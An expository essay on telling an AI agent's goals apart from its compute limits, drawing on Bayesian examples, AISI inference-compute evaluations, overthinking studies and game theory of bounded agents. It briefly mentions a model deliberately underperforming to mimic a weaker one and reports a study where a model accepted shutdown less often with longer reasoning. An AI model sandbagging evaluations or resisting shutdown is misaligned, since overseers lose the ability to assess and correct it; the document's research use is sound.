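An agent that fails at a task may have been unable to do it, or it may have been aiming at something else. An observer can't tell which without assuming something about the agent's ability. The failing law student in Critch and Krueger's example has a poor memory and reads slowly, so people usually blame a lack of ability. If a student with an excellent memory and a fast reading speed fails the same exam, a lack of motivation is more likely.

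Inability and unwillingness also call for different remedies. Critch and Krueger describe a well-intentioned attorney who nearly failed law school and needed many attempts to pass the bar exam. A client with a serious lawsuit should look for someone more skilled, because extra goodwill would not help. An operator who mistakes an AI agent's small compute budget for a wrong goal may retrain an agent that only needed more time. The opposite mistake may lead the operator to buy more compute for an agent that has the wrong goal, making the agent better at pursuing that goal.

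### How the assumed budget changes the conclusion

Put an AI agent in the student's place. Call it *willing* if its goal is to pass the exam, and *unwilling* if it has some other goal or none (the words imply nothing about feelings). Before seeing any results, the observer thinks the two are equally likely. She expects an unwilling agent to fail 95% of the time, since it might still pass by luck. If the agent's budget is $b$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is unwilling after one failure:

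$$P(\text{unwilling} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unwilling})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unwilling}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{willing}, b)}.$$

With a small budget, suppose that even a willing agent fails 80% of the time. The result is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, so the observer has learned almost nothing about the agent's goal. With a large budget, suppose that a willing agent fails only 5% of the time. The same failure now gives 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. (The failure rates are invented.)

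Each repeat of the exam at the small budget adds little evidence if the agent fails. Ten independent failures raise the probability of unwillingness from 50% to 85%, which is lower than the probability after a single failure at the large budget. A pass is much more informative than a failure. A willing agent with a small budget passes 20% of the time and an unwilling one 5% of the time, so a single pass lowers the probability of unwillingness from 50% to 20%.

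If the observer doesn't know the budget and thinks small and large equally likely, then after one failure there is a 69% chance that the agent is unwilling, a 29% chance that it is willing with a small budget, and a 2% chance that it is willing with a large one. Learning the budget would shift her estimate substantially in either direction. If she instead assumes that the agent has unlimited compute and the information it needs to pass the exam, she is assuming that a willing agent never fails, so a single failure will make her certain that the agent is unwilling.

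A false belief can also look like a bad goal. In another of Critch and Krueger's examples, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it, and her intern knows about the allergy. If the intern assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct, he must conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the patient is no longer allergic. It is more sensible for him to conclude that she doesn't know about the allergy, and to ask her.

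To show that an agent was unwilling to do a task, an observer needs a lower bound on its ability, meaning a reason to think it could have succeeded if it had tried, whereas showing that it was unable requires an upper bound, meaning a reason to think it would have failed anyway. Critch and Krueger note that knowing an agent's computational resources is never enough to give a useful lower bound, because a machine with a lot of computing power may still run a bad program.

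### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

The observer in the exam example knew how often a willing agent would fail. Without that knowledge, no amount of observation can distinguish an agent's goals from its limits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for a machine inferring what a person wants from their behavior. The proof does not depend on which of them is the observer, so it also applies to a person observing a machine.

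Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which is its goal, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any goal into behaviour. The planner accounts for all of the agent's skill, bias and limited computing power. The agent's policy $\pi$, the complete rule for what it does in every situation, is then $p(R)$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and must infer $p$ and $R$ from it. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever goal it receives.

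The delivery program from earlier, which returned a 64-minute round when a 55-minute one existed, shows how wide the choice is. All of these descriptions fit its behaviour:

- It wants a short round but can check only some of the possible orders.
- It wants a long round, but its planner reverses every goal before acting on it.
- It wants nothing, and would return this round whatever its goal.
- It wants to return exactly this round, and has planned perfectly.

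An observer would normally reject the last three as absurd, and might naturally justify this with Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together. They show that, by this measure, the absurd descriptions are at least as simple as the sensible one.

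Any pair of planner and goal that produces the agent's policy also describes that policy, since a short extra instruction applies the planner to the goal. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair in which the agent wants nothing and the pair in which it wants to do exactly what it does each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as any pair can be. The pair with the reversed goal is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent's goal from its opposite.

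The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. A realistic account of human planning has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the policy alone doesn't settle those disagreements. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure length, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short.

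More observation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so further actions would add nothing. The practical danger is large because, whatever a machine does to serve a goal inferred in this way, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some goal that fits the evidence.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The 80% and 5% failure rates in the exam example are assumptions of this kind. The latent inference budget model likewise assumes a search procedure, which lets it recover a goal and a budget together.

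### Evidence that narrows the choice

Someone observing a machine may be able to look up how it plans, which is a considerable advantage over observing a person. If the developer's documentation shows that the delivery program searches three steps ahead, the observer can work out what it would do under each goal and compare that with what it did. This is harder with a language model. Its developer knows how the network computes each token, but nobody can tell from this how the model turns an instruction into a plan.

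An operator can also change only the budget. If the agent in the exam example fails with a small budget and then passes with a large one, the probability that it is unwilling falls to 6%. If it fails both times, the probability rises to 96%. This test works only if the agent's goal stays the same when its budget changes, and if more computation helps a willing agent. The second assumption rules out the reversed goal for the delivery program, whose round gets shorter as its planning time increases from two seconds to eight minutes. If its goal were a long round, more computation would be making it worse at achieving that goal.

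If the operator can't change the budget, they can make the task easier instead. A willing agent that lacks compute should pass a version that needs less of it, whereas an agent with another goal has no reason to do better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers each model's abilities from subtasks, then tests whether the model uses them on the full task. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use the abilities they had shown, especially when they had to gather information. Combining several skills over a long task may be a separate skill that the models lacked, which weakens this result as evidence of unwillingness.

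Researchers can also study an agent's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, small programs that try to read specific information from that activity. In this case, the information is the agent's internal map of its surroundings and the steps it plans to take. If an agent walks into a wall where its map shows an open corridor, the mistake probably comes from the map and not from the goal.

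All these tests become less reliable if a model deliberately underperforms, because it could imitate the failures of a model with less compute.

### What happens when evaluators raise the budget

Evaluators can measure how often a willing agent fails at a given budget. The largest study of this so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far above the usual ones.

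The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the system reported whether each answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). Without feedback, the system confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In both conditions the model could keep submitting new answers, and software summarised the earlier parts of long runs so that the model could continue past its normal memory limit. A run ended early if a separate language model judged that the agent was repeatedly submitting the same answer.

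The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level. Where published tests use a range of budgets, McFadyen and colleagues counted the gain from the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
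| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the benchmark's own scale) |

The two large gains varied by 10 or 11 points on either side of the average, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it.

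The paper's software gains are much smaller than the one in AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, which reports a rise of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two figures are compatible because 1 million tokens is near the bottom of the usual range for both software benchmarks, while the paper measures gains from the top of that range, after most of the improvement has occurred. The range is so wide on TerminalBench because its time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. An agent that fails at a normal budget may therefore still be short of compute.

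The other two benchmarks test hacking skills, and AISI had collected the data earlier, with feedback only. One has 71 short tasks, each with a budget of 50 million tokens. All ten models tested on it were still improving at that limit, and AISI had previously found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The other is a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

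In cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take that person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, but an observer can still use it to check roughly whether an agent had enough compute before drawing any conclusion about its goal.

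Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older models did. One of AISI's measures is the length of the cyber tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. An observer who judges by older models will therefore underestimate how much a small budget limits a newer model, and will be too quick to blame its failures on its goal.

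McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between generations to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

HealthBench shows the risk of relying on budget tests alone. All six models stopped improving within the benchmark's usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues add that the plateau may be due to missing medical knowledge, the grading, or the software around the model. None of these explanations implies that the models were unwilling. In the exam example, an observer who saw failures at both budgets was 96%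 confident that the agent was unwilling. If the limit is knowledge, and a willing agent fails 80% of the time at either budget, the observer should be only 59% confident.

How a failed run ends is also evidence. On TerminalBench with feedback, 13% of all runs used up their tokens and 21% ended because the agent kept repeating an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 0.3% and 31%, so almost none of the failures there came from running out of tokens. The agents had stopped producing new answers, and a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

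### When more computation causes the failure

AISI's curves can't show that extra computation does harm, because a run keeps its credit once any of its answers is correct, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. For runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also scored the first or last answer alone. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then changed to a wrong one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they kept their correct answers.

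In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, so the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, a leading model at the time, was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, it tried to use every number in the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this task.

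The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked the model for more or less reasoning, or let it answer each question five times and compared its shortest answers with its longest. The largest drop in accuracy came from the second set-up, where DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that gets confused early may then write more. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers set the length themselves. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both set-ups, so its errors are harder to explain by early confusion.

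In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it some examples with real grades largely corrected this. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests even with more reasoning, and the effect on logic puzzles varied from model to model. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

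In one test of models' apparent goals, Gema and colleagues asked whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with much more. o3's rate rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. Questionnaire answers may not predict what a model would do, but these cast doubt on the assumption that an agent's goal stays the same when an operator changes its budget.

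If more computation can make an agent's answers worse, a large compute budget no longer guarantees that a willing agent will rarely fail. Suppose that the agent in the exam example, when willing, reasons for so long that it abandons correct answers and fails 40% of the time. One failure should then make the observer 70% confident that the agent is unwilling, but she will be 95% confident if she still assumes that a willing agent fails only 5% of the time.

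*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning than correct ones. Harder questions could account for both the errors and the extra length. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when a model changes its answer and links extended reasoning to abandoning correct answers.

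To tell whether a failure came from too little computation or too much, an observer can again stop the model's written reasoning partway and ask for an answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this at successive points and finds the earliest point at which accuracy is highest. If a model answers correctly when stopped halfway but wrongly when it finishes reasoning, it was able to solve the problem, and a larger budget would not have helped.

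## Cooperation between self-interested agents when computation has a cost

An observer who has worked out an agent's goal and compute budget still has to predict what the agent will do when its goal conflicts with someone else's. Game theory predicts this by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The standard theory ignores the time and memory that strategies take to run. Taking these into account removes some equilibria and creates new ones, including some in which agents cooperate in ways that unbounded agents never would.

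### The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

Suppose two delivery firms share a loading bay. Every morning, their scheduling programs simultaneously decide whether to keep to half of the time slot (cooperate) or overrun their half (defect). The first number in each cell is program 1's payoff and the second is program 2's.

| | Program 2 cooperates | Program 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
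| Program 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each program earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

If the lease on the bay runs for exactly 100 mornings, unbounded agents still defect on all of them, even though each program can answer a defection by defecting the next day. The argument is called *backward induction* because it starts at the end. Nothing follows morning 100, so both programs defect then. Both can predict this on morning 99, so cooperating that day can't lead to cooperation the next, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to morning 98, and so on back to the first. Each program earns 100 over the lease instead of 300.

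People often cooperate in this game, sometimes in every round. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass find it hard to call these people irrational, since they earn much more than players who always defect. A simple strategy called *tit for tat* has also done very well in tournaments between computer programs. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

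### Players that are small automata

One way to explain this cooperation is to limit the programs the players can run. In 1985, the game theorist Abraham Neyman modeled each player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

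A program that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last one needs 100 states. If it returned to an earlier state while its partner was still cooperating, it would loop forever and never reach the defection. A cap on the number of states can therefore rule out the last-round defection that backward induction starts from. Suppose both programs in the loading-bay game have at most 50 states, and a payoff counts 5% less for each morning it is delayed. Mutual tit for tat is then an equilibrium. A 50-state program that ever defects on a tit-for-tat partner must do so by round 50, and it loses more from the partner's retaliation than it could gain at the end.

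One objection is that the modeller has chosen the limit to produce cooperation. Nothing about the loading bay justifies a limit of 50 states, and a real program needs only seven bits of memory to count to 100. Neyman, and later Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994), found cooperative equilibria between much larger automata. Halpern and Pass explain that these strategies make the players remember a short sequence of random moves, which uses up many of their states. They consider the strategies too complicated to explain why ordinary people cooperate.

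In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein proposed a model in which a player may choose an automaton of any size, but its payoff falls with the number of states. This is less arbitrary than a cap on size, but it doesn't make tit for tat stable. When two tit-for-tat programs cooperate every round, neither uses its defecting state, so a player can raise its payoff by deleting that state. Its program then always cooperates, and the other player does best by always defecting.

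### Machine games

Halpern and Pass generalise Rubinstein's idea to any kind of program and any kind of cost. In a *machine game*, each player $i$ chooses a program $M_i$, which they call a machine. The machine reads the player's private information $t_i$ and produces an action $a_i$. A complexity function gives the run a number $c_i$, which may stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or some mixture of these. The player's utility $u_i(t, a, c)$ depends on everyone's information, actions and complexities. If $U_i$ is the average of this utility over everything the player is uncertain about, the machines are in equilibrium when, for every player $i$ and every alternative machine $M_i'$,

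$$U_i(M_i, M_{-i}) \geq U_i(M_i', M_{-i}),$$

where $M_{-i}$ stands for the other players' machines. This is the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium with the cost of computing added to the payoffs. Because one player's utility can depend on another's complexity, the definition also covers races, such as a quiz in which the first contestant to press the buzzer gets to answer.

Halpern and Pass give a one-player example similar to Savage's bet on a digit of π. The player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. In the machine game, the player works out the answer only if the computation costs less than the extra dollar a right answer earns, and otherwise declines.

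The definition includes the cost of running a machine but not the cost of finding the best one. Halpern and Pass think this is appropriate for players experienced enough to know each machine's cost and performance. But finding the best machine can be very hard, as Chen and Tang (2015) show in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the loading-bay game. They show that it is NP-complete to decide whether any reply can earn at least a given total against an opponent whose strategy runs in polynomial time. A proposed reply is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick general method of finding one. A player may therefore have ample compute to run the opponent's strategy but far too little to work out the best reply. So an equilibrium in a machine game is a better guide to how experienced players will act than to how an agent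 will act against a new opponent.

### A small charge for counting rounds

To explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass impose a fixed penalty on any machine that uses memory. In their version of the game, each machine receives its partner's last move before every round, so tit for tat needs no memory. Later payoffs also count for less, with a payoff in round $m$ multiplied by $\delta^m$, where $\delta$ is the *discount factor*.

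Take the loading-bay game with 100 mornings and a discount factor of 0.95. The best reply to tit for tat, ignoring the charge, is to cooperate for 99 mornings and defect on the last, when the partner has no chance to respond. The program then earns 5 instead of 3. At the start of the lease, this gain is worth

$$2 \times 0.95^{100} \approx 0.012.$$

To collect it, the program has to know which morning is the last. If the memory needed for counting costs 0.013, the program does better by not counting. That cost is tiny compared with the value of the whole lease, which is about 56.7 if both programs always cooperate and 18.9 if they always defect.

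Halpern and Pass prove their result for payoffs of 3, −3, 5 and −5, which penalize defection more heavily than the payoffs here, so the other deviations need checking again. The table compares each deviation with tit for tat when the partner plays tit for tat, before any deduction for memory.

| Deviation | Payoffs in the affected rounds | Change in value at the start | Needs memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
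| Defect in round 100 only | 5 instead of 3 | +0.012 | Yes |
| Defect in rounds 99 and 100 | 5, 1 instead of 3, 3 | +0.0006 | Yes |
| Defect in rounds 98 and 100 | 5, 0, 5 instead of 3, 3, 3 | +0.006 | Yes |
| Defect in round 1 only | 5, 0 instead of 3, 3 | −0.81 | No |
| Always defect | 5, then 1 every round | −34.0 | No |

Three of these deviations increase the payoff, but all three require counting the rounds, and none gains enough to offset the cost of counting. No other plan that uses memory can gain more than 0.012 either. Before the last round, defecting on a cooperating partner gains 2, but restoring cooperation means earning 0 instead of 3 the next morning, a loss of 2.85 after discounting.

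A program without memory could also defect with a small probability whenever its partner has just cooperated, so that its first defection might fall on the last morning. But the first defection is more likely to fall on any given earlier morning, from the second onwards, than on the last, and early defections lose far more than the final one gains. A program that defects in this way with a probability of 1%, and otherwise cooperates, loses about 0.15 on average. Mutual tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium.

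Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, analyse when a machine has reason to change its plan partway through. They treat a machine's internal state as all it knows, and point out that an agent may rationally choose to forget things if remembering lowers its utility. A program that leaves out a counter for this reason doesn't know when morning 100, the last one, has come, so it has no reason to switch to defecting then.

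The charge needed depends heavily on the length of the game. Over ten mornings, the last-round gain is worth about 1.2 at the start, so the charge would have to be about a hundred times larger. Without discounting, the gain is 2 however long the game lasts, and Halpern and Pass then require the charge for memory to keep growing with the number of rounds.

Halpern and Pass themselves raise an objection that also applies to resource-rational analysis: a modeller can get any desired result by choosing the costs, here by giving every alternative strategy too high a cost. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. As a test, they propose showing players a counter of the rounds remaining, like the lap counters that competitive swimmers use. If the players then behave differently, the effort of keeping count was probably affecting their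 choices.

The result also depends on tit for tat having no computation cost. A program that always cooperates doesn't need to read its partner's last move. If reading that move cost 0.01 over the whole game, the simpler program would do better against a tit-for-tat partner, and the equilibrium would fail for the same reason as in Rubinstein's model. The cost function therefore has to assign a cost to counting rounds but not to reacting to the last move. This is plausible for people, who can easily copy a move but may lose count over a hundred rounds. It is much less plausible for a scheduling program with a calendar. The model reasonably explains human cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a machine.

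### When only one player pays for memory

A person who finds it hard to count rounds may well play against a machine that counts them effortlessly. Halpern and Pass show that cooperation can survive in this case. In their equilibrium, the player whose payoff is reduced by using memory plays tit for tat, while the other player cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Suppose a human dispatcher replaces one program in the loading-bay game. She and the machine would each earn 3 on the first 99 mornings, but on the last she would earn 0 and the machine 5. If counting took her no effort, she would defect on mornings 99 and 100, because the machine will defect on morning 100 whatever she does. Together these defections would be worth about 0.018 to her at the start of the lease, so tit for tat is her best reply only if the effort of counting outweighs that gain, rather than the earlier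 0.012.

The dispatcher should therefore expect the machine to cooperate until the end and then defect without warning. In this game she loses very little from the final defection, because every morning has the same stakes and the last one is heavily discounted. The danger is greater when the last round matters most, such as when one side pays in full and trusts the other to deliver afterwards. The dispatcher can reduce her risk by keeping the stakes low in the last round.

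In theory, giving her a display of the mornings remaining would make things worse. If both players can count without effort, backward induction leads them both to defect from the first morning. Her difficulty in counting makes cooperation possible for the other 99 mornings. An end date that neither side knows would be safer, because the machine could not then pick out the last morning.

Unequal compute also matters when a player needs to be unpredictable. Even professional tennis players switch the direction of their serve too often for it to be random. Halpern and Pass explain that both randomising well and spotting a pattern take concentration. Imperfect randomising is good enough against an opponent for whom detecting the pattern would take more effort than it is worth. A machine that could detect it without effort would have an advantage.

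### When no equilibrium exists

Every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but a machine game, in which players choose programs and payoffs can depend on the computation used, may have none. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass change the game by slightly reducing a player's payoff for randomising. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well on average as any random mixture and avoids this reduction, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if both use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching to a move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

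Making the first 10,000 steps of computation free doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and Pass point out that a machine that gets its randomness from a limited number of fair coin tosses can't produce a probability of exactly 1/3. But it can come extremely close, so the players can reach a near-equilibrium in which neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. Halpern and Pass also prove that, under certain conditions, an exact equilibrium exists whenever randomising is free.

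Other limits on agents can also leave a game without an equilibrium. In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2004), Bowling and Veloso study agents that can follow only some of the possible policies. A robot may be too slow for certain manoeuvres, for example, or may have to act the same way in two situations because it cannot tell them apart. In a *restricted equilibrium*, no agent can gain by switching to another policy that its own limits allow. Bowling and Veloso give an example of a game with no restricted equilibrium, and conditions that guarantee one.

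This matters for agents that learn by repeatedly adjusting to one another. If they learn best responses, they can settle only at an equilibrium, so they will keep changing if their limits have removed every equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso give the example of *Q-learning*, a standard method that learns one fixed action for each situation and so can't learn to randomise. A person may wait for ever for two such programs to behave stably, even though neither is faulty.

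Changing the compute budget can also change which arrangements are stable. Chen and Tang study the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma between machines with limited running time. Raising the limit enough creates some equilibria and destroys others, because the machines can now run strategies that were too slow before, including profitable deviations from the old equilibria. Two agents may therefore abandon a stable arrangement after an upgrade, even though their goals haven't changed. The result doesn't depend on a cost function chosen to produce cooperation, since Chen and Tang set only a time limit and their result holds for a wide range of limits. But they don't show that the equilibria lost or gained are cooperative.

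### Bargaining over what to compute

Before two agents can agree to work together, they often have to work out what a joint plan would be worth, which takes time they could use to work on their own plans. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) treats the choice of what to compute as part of an agent's bargaining strategy.

Their example is also about two delivery firms. Each firm can plan routes for its own vans and parcels, or the two can pool their vans and parcels to save mileage. All three planning problems (firm 1's, firm 2's and the joint one) are too hard to solve perfectly before the deadline. Each firm's program has an anytime algorithm and a fixed number of computing steps, and it can spend each step on any of the three problems. Neither program can see which problem the other is working on.

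At the deadline, one program offers the other a payment for joining the joint plan it has found. If the other accepts, the proposer keeps the rest of the joint plan's value. If the other refuses, each firm uses the plan it found for itself, whose value is called the firm's *fallback*. In a *deliberation equilibrium*, each program makes the best available choices about what to compute, offer and accept at every stage, given the other's strategy and its own beliefs about what the other has computed.

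A program that knows it will receive the offer should spend all its time on its own problem, then accept any offer at least as good as its fallback. It can't use a joint plan that it finds itself, and working on one would only weaken its fallback. The proposer's choice is also simple if both programs know in advance how fast each algorithm improves. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of the two firms' own plans, and $V_J$ the value of the joint plan, each after a full budget of computing. The proposer, firm 1, works only on the joint problem if

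$$V_J - V_2 > V_1,$$

and then offers firm 2 exactly $V_2$. If the inequality runs the other way, it works only on its own problem and makes no acceptable offer. Dividing its time would weaken both plans.

The following invented values show how the budget affects the result.

| Situation | $V_1$ | $V_2$ | $V_J$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs compute all night | 100 | 80 | 200 | Firm 1 offers 80 and keeps 120 |
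| Both programs compute for one hour | 90 | 72 | 155 | No deal, because pooling would leave firm 1 with 83 |
| All night, and firm 2 has a faster computer | 100 | 95 | 200 | Firm 1 offers 95 and keeps 105 |

With only an hour, the firms fail to cooperate even though their goals and possible savings are unchanged. The joint problem is larger, and firm 1's program can't find a good enough plan in time. An observer might mistake this for unwillingness to share. The faster computer earns firm 2 an extra 15 only by raising the price of firm 2's agreement, since nobody carries out the plan it finds. A person who expects a take-it-or-leave-it offer from such a machine would likewise do better to spend her time improving her own alternative than looking for a better joint plan.

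The proposer's task is harder when it can't predict how quickly the algorithms will improve. It may switch problems as results come in, and may also spend time on the other firm's problem to estimate the lowest offer that firm would accept. If it guesses too low, it loses the deal. When neither program knows which of them will make the offer, some cases have no equilibrium in which both follow fixed computing plans. In those cases, each has to choose at random what to work on, so even an observer who knew both budgets could not predict their choices.

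In *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* (2002), Larson and Sandholm let the programs exchange offers while they compute. Apart from some special cases, the programs still make no offers until the first deadline, because an early offer reveals something about the plans a program has found, and the other side can use this to demand more. A person bargaining with such a program could easily mistake its silence for a lack of interest. Larson and Sandholm also found that the side with the later deadline doesn't always have the stronger position, because it also matters who gets to make the offer when the first deadline arrives.

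The objection about chosen cost functions doesn't apply here, because agents can compute without penalty until the deadline and the model often predicts that no deal will happen. The questionable assumptions are that each side knows how well the other's algorithms perform, and that the computation needed to work out the equilibrium strategy can be ignored. With uncertain algorithms, the time that Larson and Sandholm's method needs to find the proposer's strategy can grow exponentially with the square of the number of computing steps, so a designer would have to run it well before the bargaining began.

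### Cooperation by proof

Two programs can also cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's source code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a simple program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The best response to this program is to submit an exact copy of it. But the program is fragile, because it defects against a copy that differs only in a programmer's comment.

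Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies FairBot, a program that can cooperate with an opponent whose program differs from its own. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof, of at most $k$ characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough. Mutual defection may seem more likely, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them gave the right answer for a valid reason.

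The explanation comes from a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. Suppose a proof system can prove the statement "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true". By the theorem, it can then prove $p$ itself. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it can't be applied directly to a real program. Critch proves a version with a limit. Let $\Box_n\, p$ mean that $p$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters, and let $\vdash$ mean that the system can prove what follows. If

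$$\vdash \forall k:\ \Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k),$$

then there is some threshold $\hat{k}$ for which

$$\vdash \forall k > \hat{k}:\ p(k).$$

The condition is that the permitted proof length $f(k)$ must eventually outgrow $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$. The logarithm appears because writing the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ characters. $\mathcal{E}$ accounts for the extra length needed when the system proves that a proof exists. Critch expects this extra length to be roughly proportional to the length of the original proof in practical systems, in which case $f(k)$ only needs to grow faster than $\log k$. FairBot's limit is $k$ itself, which grows much faster than $\log k$ (when $k$ is a million, $\log_2 k$ is about 20).

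Let $p(k)$ be the statement that two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, both FairBots will find it and cooperate, so the theorem's premise is true by design. The proof that they cooperate uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If ψ has a short proof, then the FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ has a short proof.
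2. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate, which is still within the limit of $k$ characters.
3. The FairBots find this proof and cooperate. So if ψ has a short proof, the FairBots cooperate, which is exactly what ψ states.
4. The first three steps are therefore a proof of ψ. For large $k$ this proof is short enough, so the FairBots do cooperate.

The programs can differ, and can even be written in different programming languages. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate if each does so on finding a proof that the other will, provided that their limits are large enough and grow with the length of the other's code. A program that defects can't exploit FairBot, because there will be no proof that it cooperates (assuming that the proof system proves only true statements). So no program can get the payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator when it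 plays against FairBot. The most it can get is 3, which another FairBot gets.

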